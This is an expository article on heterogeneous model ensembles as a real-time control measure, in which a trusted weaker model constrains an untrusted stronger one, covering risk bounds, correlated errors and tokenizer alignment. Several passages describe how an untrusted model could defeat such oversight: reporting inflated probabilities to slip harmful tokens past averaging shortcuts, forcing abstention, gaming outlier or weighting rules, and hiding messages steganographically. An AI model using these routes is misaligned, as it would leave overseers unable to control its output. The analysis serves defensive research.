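# Heterogeneous model ensembles for real-time oversight of language models

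## How the models are combined and what would count as control

A heterogeneous model ensemble is two or more different language models that produce a single text together. At each step, every model predicts what should come next, and a fixed rule turns these predictions into one output. The models may differ in developer, training data or size, and they often divide text into pieces differently.

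Most ensembles are built to give better answers, but they might also be used for oversight. Suppose an organisation runs a strong model whose aims it cannot vouch for, along with a weaker model that it has good reason to think harmless. If each piece of text depends on both models, the weaker one could in principle constrain the stronger one while they generate the answer.

The weaker model is trusted only in the sense that it is assumed not to aim at harm; it can still make many mistakes. Nothing is assumed about the untrusted model's aims. It may be benign, but a guarantee counts only if it holds for any probabilities that model reports, including ones chosen to defeat the arrangement.

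### How a language model writes

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which an illustrative model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the computer picks a word at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text (now 0.77 for "the"). This repeats until the model produces an end marker.

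Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a longer stretch, so the probability of "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Continuing through the end marker gives the probability of a complete response.

Real models read and write text in units called tokens, not words. A token can be anything from a single byte to a whole word or more. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits text into tokens. A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can produce, and its next-token distribution is the list of probabilities it assigns to each of them.

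Developers usually derive a tokenizer's vocabulary from a large body of text. The common procedures give frequent strings their own tokens and split rare ones into pieces, so vocabularies vary widely with the text and with many small design decisions. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers, with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries for a byte-level tokenizer to about 256,000.

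### Why two predictions do not line up

According to Altıntaş and colleagues, the tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3.2 keeps the word "doctor" whole, while the tokenizer for Comma, a model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, splits it into "do" and "ctor".

Suppose both models continue a sentence in which "doctor" is the obvious next word. Llama gives a high probability to "doctor", while Comma gives a high probability to "do" and makes "ctor" likely only at the next step. The two lists of probabilities can't be added entry by entry, because they have different lengths (128,256 entries for Llama and 64,000 for Comma) and the same position stands for different strings. Matching the entries by spelling does not help much either. Both lists contain "do", but its probability in Comma's list includes the cases where the word continues as "doctor", while in Llama's list it mostly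 excludes them, so the models would appear to disagree even if they fully agreed on the next word.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states the general requirement that the probabilities of two such models must be converted to a common space, such as strings of bytes, before they can be compared. The conversion has to include every sequence of tokens that spells the same string, since Llama's vocabulary also contains fragments that can form "doctor" in several other ways.

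How often the problem arises depends on which models are paired. In *When to Ensemble*, Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025) ran 5,000 common English words through the tokenizers of three models of similar ability and found that any two of them split only 40 to 60 percent of the words the same way. For Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, which come from different companies, the figure was above 99 percent. *TokDrift* (2025) reports that even Llama 3 and Llama 4, which belong to the same family, share less than half of their vocabulary.

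A tokenizer mismatch can also cause errors after the ensemble has chosen a token. Yun and colleagues describe an ensemble that starts the name "Sofia" with the token "So". One member's tokenizer keeps "Sofia" whole, so the fragment is unlike what that member saw in training, and it predicts a stray character next. Such errors accumulate in long texts. This is a particular problem for oversight because a trusted model given such fragments judges harmless text unreliably.

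### The loop

At each step, the trusted and untrusted models read the same text, each through its own tokenizer, and each computes a next-token distribution. Software converts both distributions into a common unit, which may be a shared list of tokens, single bytes or whole words. A combination rule then determines the next piece of text. It may average or multiply the probabilities, veto text to which the trusted model assigns low probability, or use only one model's distribution for that step. The system outputs the chosen piece and appends it to the text that both models read, so neither model continues a draft of its own.

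The operator needs the probabilities themselves for this. A model that returns nothing but finished text through a commercial interface cannot take part.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, built a working example for a different purpose, to keep large models from reproducing passages of copyrighted books word for word. They paired Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduces such passages and has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that they trained only on openly licensed text. They gave TinyComma Llama's tokenizer so that the two models' token lists match; for pairs with different tokenizers, they worked byte by byte. At each step, the method looks for the distribution closest to the large model's that stays within a set distance of the small model's. The overall limit is defined relative to the small model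 alone, so the large model's probabilities cannot loosen it. The study did not involve sabotage, but oversight needs the same division of roles, with the small model limiting the large one.

The more familiar way to supervise a model is to read its answer after it finishes. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides ensemble methods into those that pick a model before any text is generated, those that combine partial text during generation, and those that compare complete responses. Waiting for the complete response lets a reviewer see how the parts of a program fit together and reject the whole program if necessary. An ensemble that combines text during generation has to judge each piece from the text before it and cannot retract what it has already emitted.

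The reviewer may miss harm that leaves no visible trace. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives two examples: planted flaws in software, and steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text or images. Both can be provably impossible to detect from the output alone, even for a far more intelligent inspector. In the paper's demonstration, a rigged image source hid fictitious credit card numbers in 150 ordinary-looking pictures, and a decoder recovered the number from every one. But the rigged source assigned its own pictures far higher probabilities than the ordinary sources did, and a sampler that compared these probabilities returned none of the rigged pictures in 30 trials. This was an easy case, since the rigged source gave its own pictures a probability of one. The paper's sampler compares complete candidates, so it is not a real-time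 method, but a loop that works piece by piece has access to the same kind of evidence.

### Three criteria

The trusted model controls the untrusted one only if risk stays bounded, the output is useful, and the system runs fast enough for real-time use.

The first criterion depends on a model's risk, which is the total probability that the model gives to unsafe outputs, those one wants to prevent, for a particular prompt. Kalai and colleagues write U for the set of unsafe outputs and p(U) for the risk of a model p. A model that would write a program with a planted flaw in 2 of 1,000 draws has a risk of 0.002 with respect to such programs.

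Let p now be the trusted model and q the ensemble. The criterion is that for some factor R, stated in advance,

q(U) ≤ R × p(U)

for every possible set U and whatever the untrusted model reports. With R = 5, the ensemble may write the flawed program in at most 10 of 1,000 draws. An equivalent condition is that q(y) ≤ R × p(y) for every single response y. (If the bound holds for all sets, it holds for sets with one member; if it holds for each response, one can add up the responses in any set.)

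The bound is attractive because it covers every set of responses, so nobody has to specify in advance what counts as harmful. But it is only a relative bound, so if the trusted model produces a flaw in 300 of 1,000 draws through incompetence, a factor of 5 permits that flaw at any rate. The probabilities p(y) and q(y) are for complete responses, so a rule that limits the untrusted model's influence on each token does not meet the criterion until someone has worked out the resulting limit for the whole response.

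The second criterion is that the output must be more useful than what the trusted model produces alone. Otherwise, the operator would have no reason to run the untrusted model. He et al. asked for short biographies and measured the share of factual claims that web search results supported. The share was 0.09 for TinyComma alone and 0.53 when it was combined with the large model, at a setting that removed at least three quarters of the large model's excess copying.

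Third, an ensemble that oversees text in real time has to produce it about as fast as the untrusted model would alone. Pairing TinyComma with Llama 3.1 70B made generation about 1.1 times slower than using the large model by itself. The small model adds less than 3 percent to the arithmetic, and He and colleagues attribute the rest of the delay to moving data and synchronizing the two models. This is close to the best case, since a larger trusted model requires more computation and working at the byte level takes roughly four steps for each English token.

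### Why safety and usefulness pull against each other

A bound that holds for every set of outputs also limits how often the ensemble gives good answers. If the trusted model solves a hard problem in 1 of 1,000 draws and the untrusted model solves it in 900, an ensemble with R = 20 can solve it in at most 20, however capable the untrusted model is. Matching the untrusted model's 900 would require R = 900, and a harmful response that the trusted model produces with a probability of one in a million could then appear about once in 1,100 draws. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. The criterion leaves the most room to use the untrusted model's ability when the trusted model occasionally finds the good answer but almost never produces the bad one.

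The same arithmetic works for average scores. On the biographies, the score rose from TinyComma's 0.09 to 0.53, a factor of about six, so an ensemble would need an R of at least roughly six to achieve that gain. The main version of the method limits the average of the logarithm of q(y)/p(y) rather than fixing an R, so individual responses can exceed any given ratio. He et al. also tried a worst-case variant that limits the ratio for every response. It balanced copying against fluency better than the main version did, but balanced copying against factual accuracy worse.

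No rule based on the probabilities alone can let the brilliant answers through and stop only the malicious ones. The trusted model assigns a low probability both to an answer that only the strong model can find and to a trap that only the strong model would set. Kalai and colleagues accept the loss of some brilliant answers because the lone "genius" in a group may also be its one malicious member. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator for cryptography that the US standards agency NIST adopted. It seemed the most elegant design available, but years later it turned out to contain a deliberate National Security Agency back door.

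An ensemble can also satisfy the first criterion trivially, by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues allow their sampler to abstain when the models do not agree enough, and they count abstention as safe. They note that the risk bound still holds with a single safe model, but an adversary can force the sampler to abstain. The untrusted model only has to put all its probability on responses that the trusted model would never give, leaving no overlap. An operator who then falls back on the trusted model gets an answer, but no better than that model would have given alone. A hostile model can therefore always remove the benefit of combining the models. At most, a guarantee can ensure that the result is not worse than the trusted model's by more than the factor R.

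### What research on accuracy leaves open

The literature on ensembles is large, but most of it addresses questions other than control. In the overview by Chen and colleagues, a table gives "performance" as the goal of every type of ensemble that works during generation. A note to the table lists one exception, a 2024 method that averages a large model with a small benign one to reduce copyright infringement and the effects of poisoned training data.

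Performance results measure how often the ensemble is right when all its members are ordinary models. For example, Yun and colleagues combined InternLM3 and Qwen2.5, two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on a set of mathematics problems. The better model solved 74.8 percent of the problems alone, and the ensemble solved 77.4 percent. To save time, one model, the drafter, writes several tokens ahead and the other checks them in a single pass. The method keeps a drafted token without further computation if the average of the two models' probabilities for it exceeds one half. This is sound when the members are honest, because such a token would have ranked first in the combined distribution anyway.

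An untrusted drafter could exploit the same shortcut to get harmful tokens through. If it reports a probability of 1 for a harmful token to which the trusted model gives 0.01, the average is 0.505 and the token is kept. This would not change the score on the mathematics problems.

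## Choosing a trusted model whose mistakes differ

The trusted model can hold back a piece of text only by giving it a low probability. If both models have picked up the same misconception, or both tend to write the same faulty line of code, the trusted model gives the error a high probability too, and the ensemble lets it through. The probabilities look the same as when the models agree on a correct answer. An operator therefore wants a trusted model that makes few mistakes, and different ones from the untrusted model, but it is often hard to get both.

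### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a million runs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Of these, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9 percent of a million random tests. But there were 1,255 tests on which at least two versions failed, including two on which eight failed,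 whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 tests with multiple failures.

The students had worked separately and still made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. That oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove unusual mistakes more readily than common ones. They cautioned that they had studied only one application, and said that N-version programming might still be useful, though less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Some proponents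 of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with an expected 115. Many agents computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed 419. Within each of the three languages, two or more programs also failed together on exactly 419 tests, which suggests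 that voting did not correct one widely shared fault.

### How often two models are wrong together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for the event that two models both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the same claims tend to fool both models. The rate of false agreement is then

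FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1−p₁) × p₂(1−p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The total can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because the models are both wrong only when the more accurate one is wrong.

Suppose the trusted model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the untrusted model accepts 5 percent. The first term is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. The square root is about 0.065, so every 0.1 of correlation adds about 0.65 percentage points.

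| Correlation of errors | False claims both models accept | Share of the untrusted model's errors that the trusted model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

Each model's accuracy is the same in every row, but the trusted model catches between none and nine tenths of the other model's errors. An operator therefore can't use the models' separate accuracy scores to determine how much protection the pair gives.

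### Whether a different model family helps

An obvious remedy is to use a trusted model from another developer. Gorbett et al. tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, including one-line facts, popular misconceptions and statements about film reviews. Each pair of models on each dataset counted as one cell, for a total of 498. The researchers took verdicts both from the probability that a model gave to "Yes" when asked if a claim was true and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read true or false from a model's internal activations.

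With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. False agreement fell only slightly, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9 percent) than within them (8.4 percent). Correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, so a reduction of this size would lower false agreement by about one percentage point. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent.

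Two of the five families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average, which put cross-family pairs at a disadvantage. Even without these two models, the benefit of pairing models from different families was at most one point.

The family comparison used probes, but an ensemble uses output probabilities. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the first type of probe did, the errors were about equally correlated (0.25 for outputs, 0.28 for probes). False agreement was higher for outputs (13.3 percent) than for probes (9.1 percent), almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The models also judged fixed claims, and their errors may correlate more when one model judges text another wrote.

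### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, and often nobody knows this in the cases where oversight matters most. Gorbett and colleagues get a lower bound from pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. Counting these cases doesn't require knowing which claim is false.

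In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those, both models also accept the true claim, which proves a false agreement rate of at least 6 percent. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim, which looks the same as a correct verdict.

On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that 2 to 11 percent were. But models that rarely contradict themselves produce a lower bound near zero however many errors they share, and an untrusted model could easily keep its answers consistent. Unlabelled verdicts don't give a useful upper bound either, since every claim that both models accept might be false.

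### Errors converge as models improve

The correlations above come from open models of mixed ability, and stronger models tend to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures.

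Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by calculating

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Their measure uses the full probabilities and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

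Adding more models does not help much if their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes by a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). By the same formula, a pair of models with that correlation is worth about 1.4 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent models would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and the reference answer was just the majority view of 100 people. But even where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated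 of all was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a safety dataset, they were right only 71 percent of the time, and the correlation was 0.60.

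Most of these tests offer a fixed set of answers, while an ensemble writes free text. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares the two formats across 67 models. In a set of hard science questions, almost none stumped every model in multiple-choice form, but a measurable share did when the models had to write their own answers. With 67 models and a short list of options, some model will usually guess right. On open-ended tasks, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models suggested.

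### The capability gap

If strong models share their errors, a weaker trusted model might be an advantage. Hossain et al. also tested five small open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, which were right 66 percent of the time. The average error correlation between a small model and a frontier model was only 0.07. Part of the drop occurs because two models with such different error rates can't reach a correlation much above 0.4, but their errors were still close to independent.

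Suppose an untrusted frontier model is wrong on 8 of every 100 comparisons. Under the formula, these averages imply that a second frontier model, equally accurate and with an error correlation of 0.56, shares about 4.8 of those errors and catches 3.2. A small model that is wrong on 34 of every 100, with an error correlation of 0.07, shares about 3.6 and catches 4.4. The small model catches more errors, but it also rejects about 30 correct answers, compared with about 3 for the second frontier model.

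Kim and colleagues observed the same effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader consistently underrated models better than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. In an ensemble, such false rejections directly make the output worse. A reviewer who doubts an answer can check it again, but a trusted model that assigns a low probability to a correct but unfamiliar step shifts the text towards a more familiar one, and both models then continue from there.

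Some of a weaker model's disagreement is still informative, though an ensemble can't identify which part from the probabilities. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the answers of weaker supervisors of 1 to 3 billion. They looked at questions that the supervisor got right but the stronger model got wrong even after training on the true answers. A strong model trained on the supervisor's answers got 42 percent of these right, so those answers contained information that the stronger model lacked. The stronger models also gained more from this training on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more.

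### Honest mistakes and deliberate harm

All of these experiments measure honest mistakes. Two benign models can share a misconception because they learned from much the same text or because a question is misleading. A model that deliberately sabotages a long program, however, can plant many kinds of flaw in many places, and a trusted model that does not aim at harm has no particular tendency to choose the same ones. The assumption that the trusted model will not independently favour the same harmful text is therefore easier to defend than the assumption that two models' honest errors are independent.

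Choosing a trusted model whose mistakes differ can still fail if the untrusted model chooses harm that resembles the trusted model's ordinary mistakes. The untrusted model can then push the correlation as high as the formula allows, so the correlation is no longer a fixed property of the pair. Even so, false agreement can't exceed the trusted model's own error rate. For deliberate harm, the important quantity is therefore how often the trusted model would accept or write the harmful text anyway. This is also why the risk bound for an ensemble uses the trusted model's risk and doesn't depend on any assumption about correlation.

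The assumption can also fail if the trusted model picked up the same harmful tendency as the untrusted model during training, for instance from text the untrusted model wrote or from the same deliberately corrupted data. Changing the model family did little to address unintentional errors, but a separate training history matters for this kind of failure.

Testing can't show whether two models fail independently when the harm is very rare. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures for software that must almost never fail. If two models each produce a harmful answer to one prompt in a million, independence predicts a joint failure once in a trillion prompts. Nobody can run enough tests to distinguish that rate from once in a billion, which is a thousand times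 higher. The operator therefore has to base the case for independence on what is known about how each developer trained its model.

### A more accurate checker or a more different one

For honest errors, the formula shows how much lower the correlation between the two models' errors must be to make up for a trusted model's lower accuracy. If the untrusted model again accepts 5 percent of false claims, a trusted model with an error rate of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.36 gives 2.9 percent false agreement. A second candidate, with an error rate of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.26, gives 3.3 percent. The second would need a correlation below about 0.21 to give less false agreement than the first, and it would probably also reject more correct text.

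In real pairs too, accuracy mattered as well as error correlation. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the pair with the least correlated errors had a false agreement rate of 4.9 percent on the dataset of short factual statements, compared with 0.6 percent for the pair with the lowest rate. On questions about short passages, the rates were 12.8 and 6.3 percent. In both cases, the least correlated pair consisted of weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the lower correlation. The pairs with the least false agreement always included at least one highly accurate model.

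Measuring false agreement directly is safer than inferring it from accuracy, correlation or the developer's name. The operator can run each candidate alongside the untrusted model on labelled examples from the intended use, then count the errors that both accept and the correct answers that only the candidate rejects. Telling a false-agreement rate of 2.2 percent from one of 2.9 percent with any confidence could require several thousand labelled false claims per pair of models. The operator should also count each kind of error separately, because an average can hide a weakness. In one controlled test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers so that a susceptible group of judges was wrong together more often. The correlation across all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though their majority decisions became less reliable.

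Accuracy should usually come first, and how much a candidate's mistakes differ from the untrusted model's should decide between candidates of similar accuracy. A small, very different model makes sense if the operator can accept losing many good answers. When the concern is deliberate harm, general accuracy matters less than how rarely the candidate produces the harmful outputs in question and whether it was trained separately from the untrusted model. The most accurate candidate will often be another frontier model, which is suitable only if the operator has better reason to trust it than to trust the model it would check.

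## Matching different vocabularies approximately

A trusted model with a separate training history usually has its own tokenizer, so the operator needs a way to compare its probabilities with the untrusted model's. Several ensemble methods from 2024 do this by translating one model's tokens into another's. The translation is approximate because it matches tokens one by one and doesn't calculate how likely each model is to write the same string.

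Some pairs of models need much less translation than others. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models share 64 percent of the tokens in their combined vocabularies, and that 92.5 percent of their tokens match exactly when they process the same text. Gemma shares about 6 percent of the combined vocabulary with models from other families, and fewer than a quarter of the tokens match on the same text.

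### Merging the vocabularies

*Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community* (Yu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) proposed the simplest method, GaC. Before generation starts, GaC merges the vocabularies into one list of all distinct tokens and records the position of each model's tokens in it. At each step, it copies each model's probabilities into the merged list, enters zero for every token the model lacks, and averages the results. It then samples a token from the average, and each model's tokenizer splits that token's text into the model's own tokens before the next step.

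GaC assumes that different tokenizers usually split words the same way. Yu and colleagues tested this on 5,000 common English words, found more than 90 percent agreement for every pair of models they tried, and concluded that conflicts could mostly be ignored. The figures for Gemma suggest this does not hold for every pair.

A small example shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose both models give the word "doctor" a probability of 0.6 and "nurse" a probability of 0.4. The untrusted model has a token for each word. The trusted model has "nurse" but writes "doctor" as "do" and then "ctor", and after "do" it is certain of "ctor". The two models agree completely, yet the merged list looks like this:

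| Entry in the merged list | Untrusted model | Trusted model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "do" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| "nurse" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The zeros have split the shared 0.6 between two entries, so a system that takes the highest average writes "nurse", which both models ranked second. The overlap between the models is calculated as 0.4 when it should be 1. A rule that multiplies the probabilities does even worse, because "nurse" is the only entry left above zero and renormalisation raises it to 1. A veto would block "doctor" because it treats the trusted model's zero as a rejection, when the zero means only that the model has no such token.

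### Matching by spelling

Another approach moves each token's probability to the most similarly spelled token in the other model's vocabulary. Software first builds a table that matches each token to the one with the smallest edit distance, the minimum number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one token into the other. At each generation step, it uses the table to move one model's probabilities into the vocabulary of the other, called the main model, and then averages the two models' probabilities. The assumption is that tokens with similar spellings have similar functions.

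*Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (2024) used this matching to train one model on the predictions of several. It replaced a stricter rule that accepted only identical tokens, but introduced what the paper calls "minor errors". PackLLM, another 2024 method, applies the matching during generation. According to Chen and colleagues, it also weights each model by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is under that model. This weighting is a poor choice for oversight because an untrusted model could increase its weight just by reporting high probabilities.

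*Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) traces several errors that garbled the ensemble's answers. When asked which American state is home to the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, one model ranked "Mass" first. The table converted this to "ass", which had the highest average, so the ensemble answered "assachusetts". In another answer, "Sun" became "un", and "Sunset Boulevard" came out as "unmasked".

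*Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025) also criticises matching by spelling alone, and includes the models' own scores when rating each match. This might improve accuracy, but in an oversight system it would let the untrusted model's reported scores influence the translation.

### Matching by learned similarity

A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens with related uses tend to have similar embeddings. Xu, Lu and Zhang (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble*, used this to build EVA. The embeddings of two models are not directly comparable, but the models' vocabularies have many tokens in common. Beforehand, EVA finds the matrix U that brings the embeddings of these shared tokens as close together as possible, by minimising the sum of

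‖e(t)U − e′(t)‖²

over the shared tokens t, where e(t) and e′(t) are the embeddings of t in the two models. It then applies U to the whole vocabulary and scores how similar each token is to each token of the main model. To reduce noise, EVA keeps at most ten matches per token and discards scores below 0.1. It also discards tokens that score about equally with many others, since these usually have no meaning of their own.

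At each step, EVA multiplies one model's probabilities by the remaining similarity scores and averages the result with the main model's probabilities. This assumes that a matrix fitted to the shared tokens also works for the rest, and that tokens with similar embeddings are interchangeable. In the mapping from LLaMA 2 to Baichuan 2, "use" has a similarity of 0.40 to "uses" and 0.32 to "utilize". If a trusted model gave "use" a probability of 0.5 and the other two words zero, and EVA kept both matches, the translation would give 0.20 to "uses" and 0.16 to "utilize". The swap is harmless here, but both words receive probability that the trusted model didn't give them.

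EVA also drops a model from a step if its top token is not among the top few of any other model (the top three for reasoning tasks). With more than two honest models, this removes outliers. In a pair, an untrusted model could use this rule to exclude the trusted model by ranking the trusted model's top token fourth. It would avoid being dropped itself by choosing its own top token from the trusted model's top three.

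Huang and colleagues designed DeePEn, which describes each token by its similarity to a set of anchor tokens. The anchors are all the tokens the vocabularies share, about 18,000 for the six models they examined. DeePEn calculates in advance how similar each token's embedding is to every anchor's, then rescales these similarities to sum to one. The method assumes that a token resembles the anchors in much the same way in every model, even though the embeddings differ.

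At each decoding step, DeePEn turns each model's distribution into a weighted average of its tokens' descriptions and averages the results across models. To convert this overall average back into a distribution over tokens, it adjusts the main model's distribution in five small steps, bringing its description closer to the average.

Five steps are not enough to finish the search, so the main model can keep more influence than its nominal weight implies. Huang and colleagues tested DeePEn on two models that share a vocabulary, where a perfect translation would give the same result as plain averaging. Plain averaging scored 45.0 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while DeePEn scored 44.2 or 45.3 percent depending on which model was the main one. They suggest that the unfinished search may turn equal weights into about 0.6 and 0.4. The effect on accuracy is small, but an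 operator would not know how much influence the trusted model actually has.

### Comparing only the likeliest tokens

*Determine-Then-Ensemble* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces UniTE, which needs no table beforehand. The operator only chooses a main model. At each step, UniTE pools the ten likeliest tokens from each model and looks up every pooled token in every model's vocabulary. If the token is there, UniTE uses its probability. If not, the model's tokenizer splits the token into pieces, and UniTE uses the probability of the first piece. UniTE then rescales each model's probabilities, averages them across models and picks the token with the highest average. For Llama 3 and Qwen2, it handles about 14 tokens per step, compared with about 170,000 for GaC.

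This fixes the "doctor" example. The trusted model has no "doctor" token, so UniTE uses the 0.6 that the model gives to "do", and the models agree again. Matching tokens by spelling or learned similarity would not have helped when translating from the trusted model, because "do" exists in both vocabularies and would be matched to itself.

But UniTE uses the probability of a word's first piece as the probability of the whole word. If the trusted model had given "do" a probability of 0.6 because it was likely to write "donkey", UniTE would still count this as support for "doctor". The correct probability for "doctor" also depends on how likely the trusted model is to write "ctor" after "do". In oversight, a harmful word could pass because it shares its first piece with a harmless one.

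Yao and colleagues do the rescaling with the softmax function, which normally turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. If it is applied to numbers that are already probabilities, no token can end up more than about 2.7 times as likely as another, so the trusted model can hardly suppress any token.

### Tokens of unequal length

Tokens vary in length, so predicting "doctor" determines six letters while predicting "do" determines only two. Even a perfect table of matches would not remove this difference, which affects any rule based on per-token probabilities. Suppose an operator blocks every token to which the trusted model gives a probability below 0.05. A word with a probability of 0.04 is blocked if it is a single token, but passes if the tokenizer splits it into two pieces with probabilities of 0.2 each.

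Averages have the same problem. *Cool-Fusion* (2024) gives the example of "Multi-task", where a model is unsure about "Multi" but fairly confident about "-task" once it has produced "Multi". An average over tokens therefore favours longer stretches of text, and models whose tokenizers lead them to produce such stretches. If two models both give the word a probability of 0.25, one as a single token and the other as two tokens with probabilities of 0.25 and 1, their geometric averages per token are 0.25 and 0.5.

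Xu and colleagues use the model with the largest vocabulary as the main model, because it tends to produce whole words, which the other model can split into its own tokens. A main model with a small vocabulary might produce "sub" on the way to "subject". The other model may have a token for "subject" but split "sub" into "s" and "ub", which is an unusual way for that model to begin the word.

One can also wait until the tokens line up. *SharedSAE* (2026), which compares the internal workings of several models on existing text, groups tokens until every model has covered the same characters. If one model has "1989" as a single token and another has "198" and "9", it compares the models after the last 9. This failed for some Khmer, Hebrew and Lao text, where tokenizers split characters and the groups grew too long. An ensemble can also combine models during generation only where the tokens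 match, as Yun and colleagues do, but then one model writes the text in between.

### What later comparisons found

The papers that introduced these methods reported sizeable gains on models that are now old. GaC beat the best single model by 3 to 4.5 percent in four of five combinations. EVA raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 32.3 to 42.9 percent. The same papers often reported poor results for rival methods. Huang and colleagues found that matching by spelling cut one pair's GSM8K score by 35.4 points, although it improved other scores. Yao and colleagues found that GaC left one group of three models 8.4 points below its best member.

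Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025) later compared four of the methods in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*. For each of six benchmarks, they combined the best two or three of five models, each with up to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Average score, two models | Average score, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by spelling | 61.6 | 59.1 |
| UniTE | 63.8 | 63.0 |
| GaC | 64.4 | 64.2 |
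| EVA | 65.4 | 65.2 |

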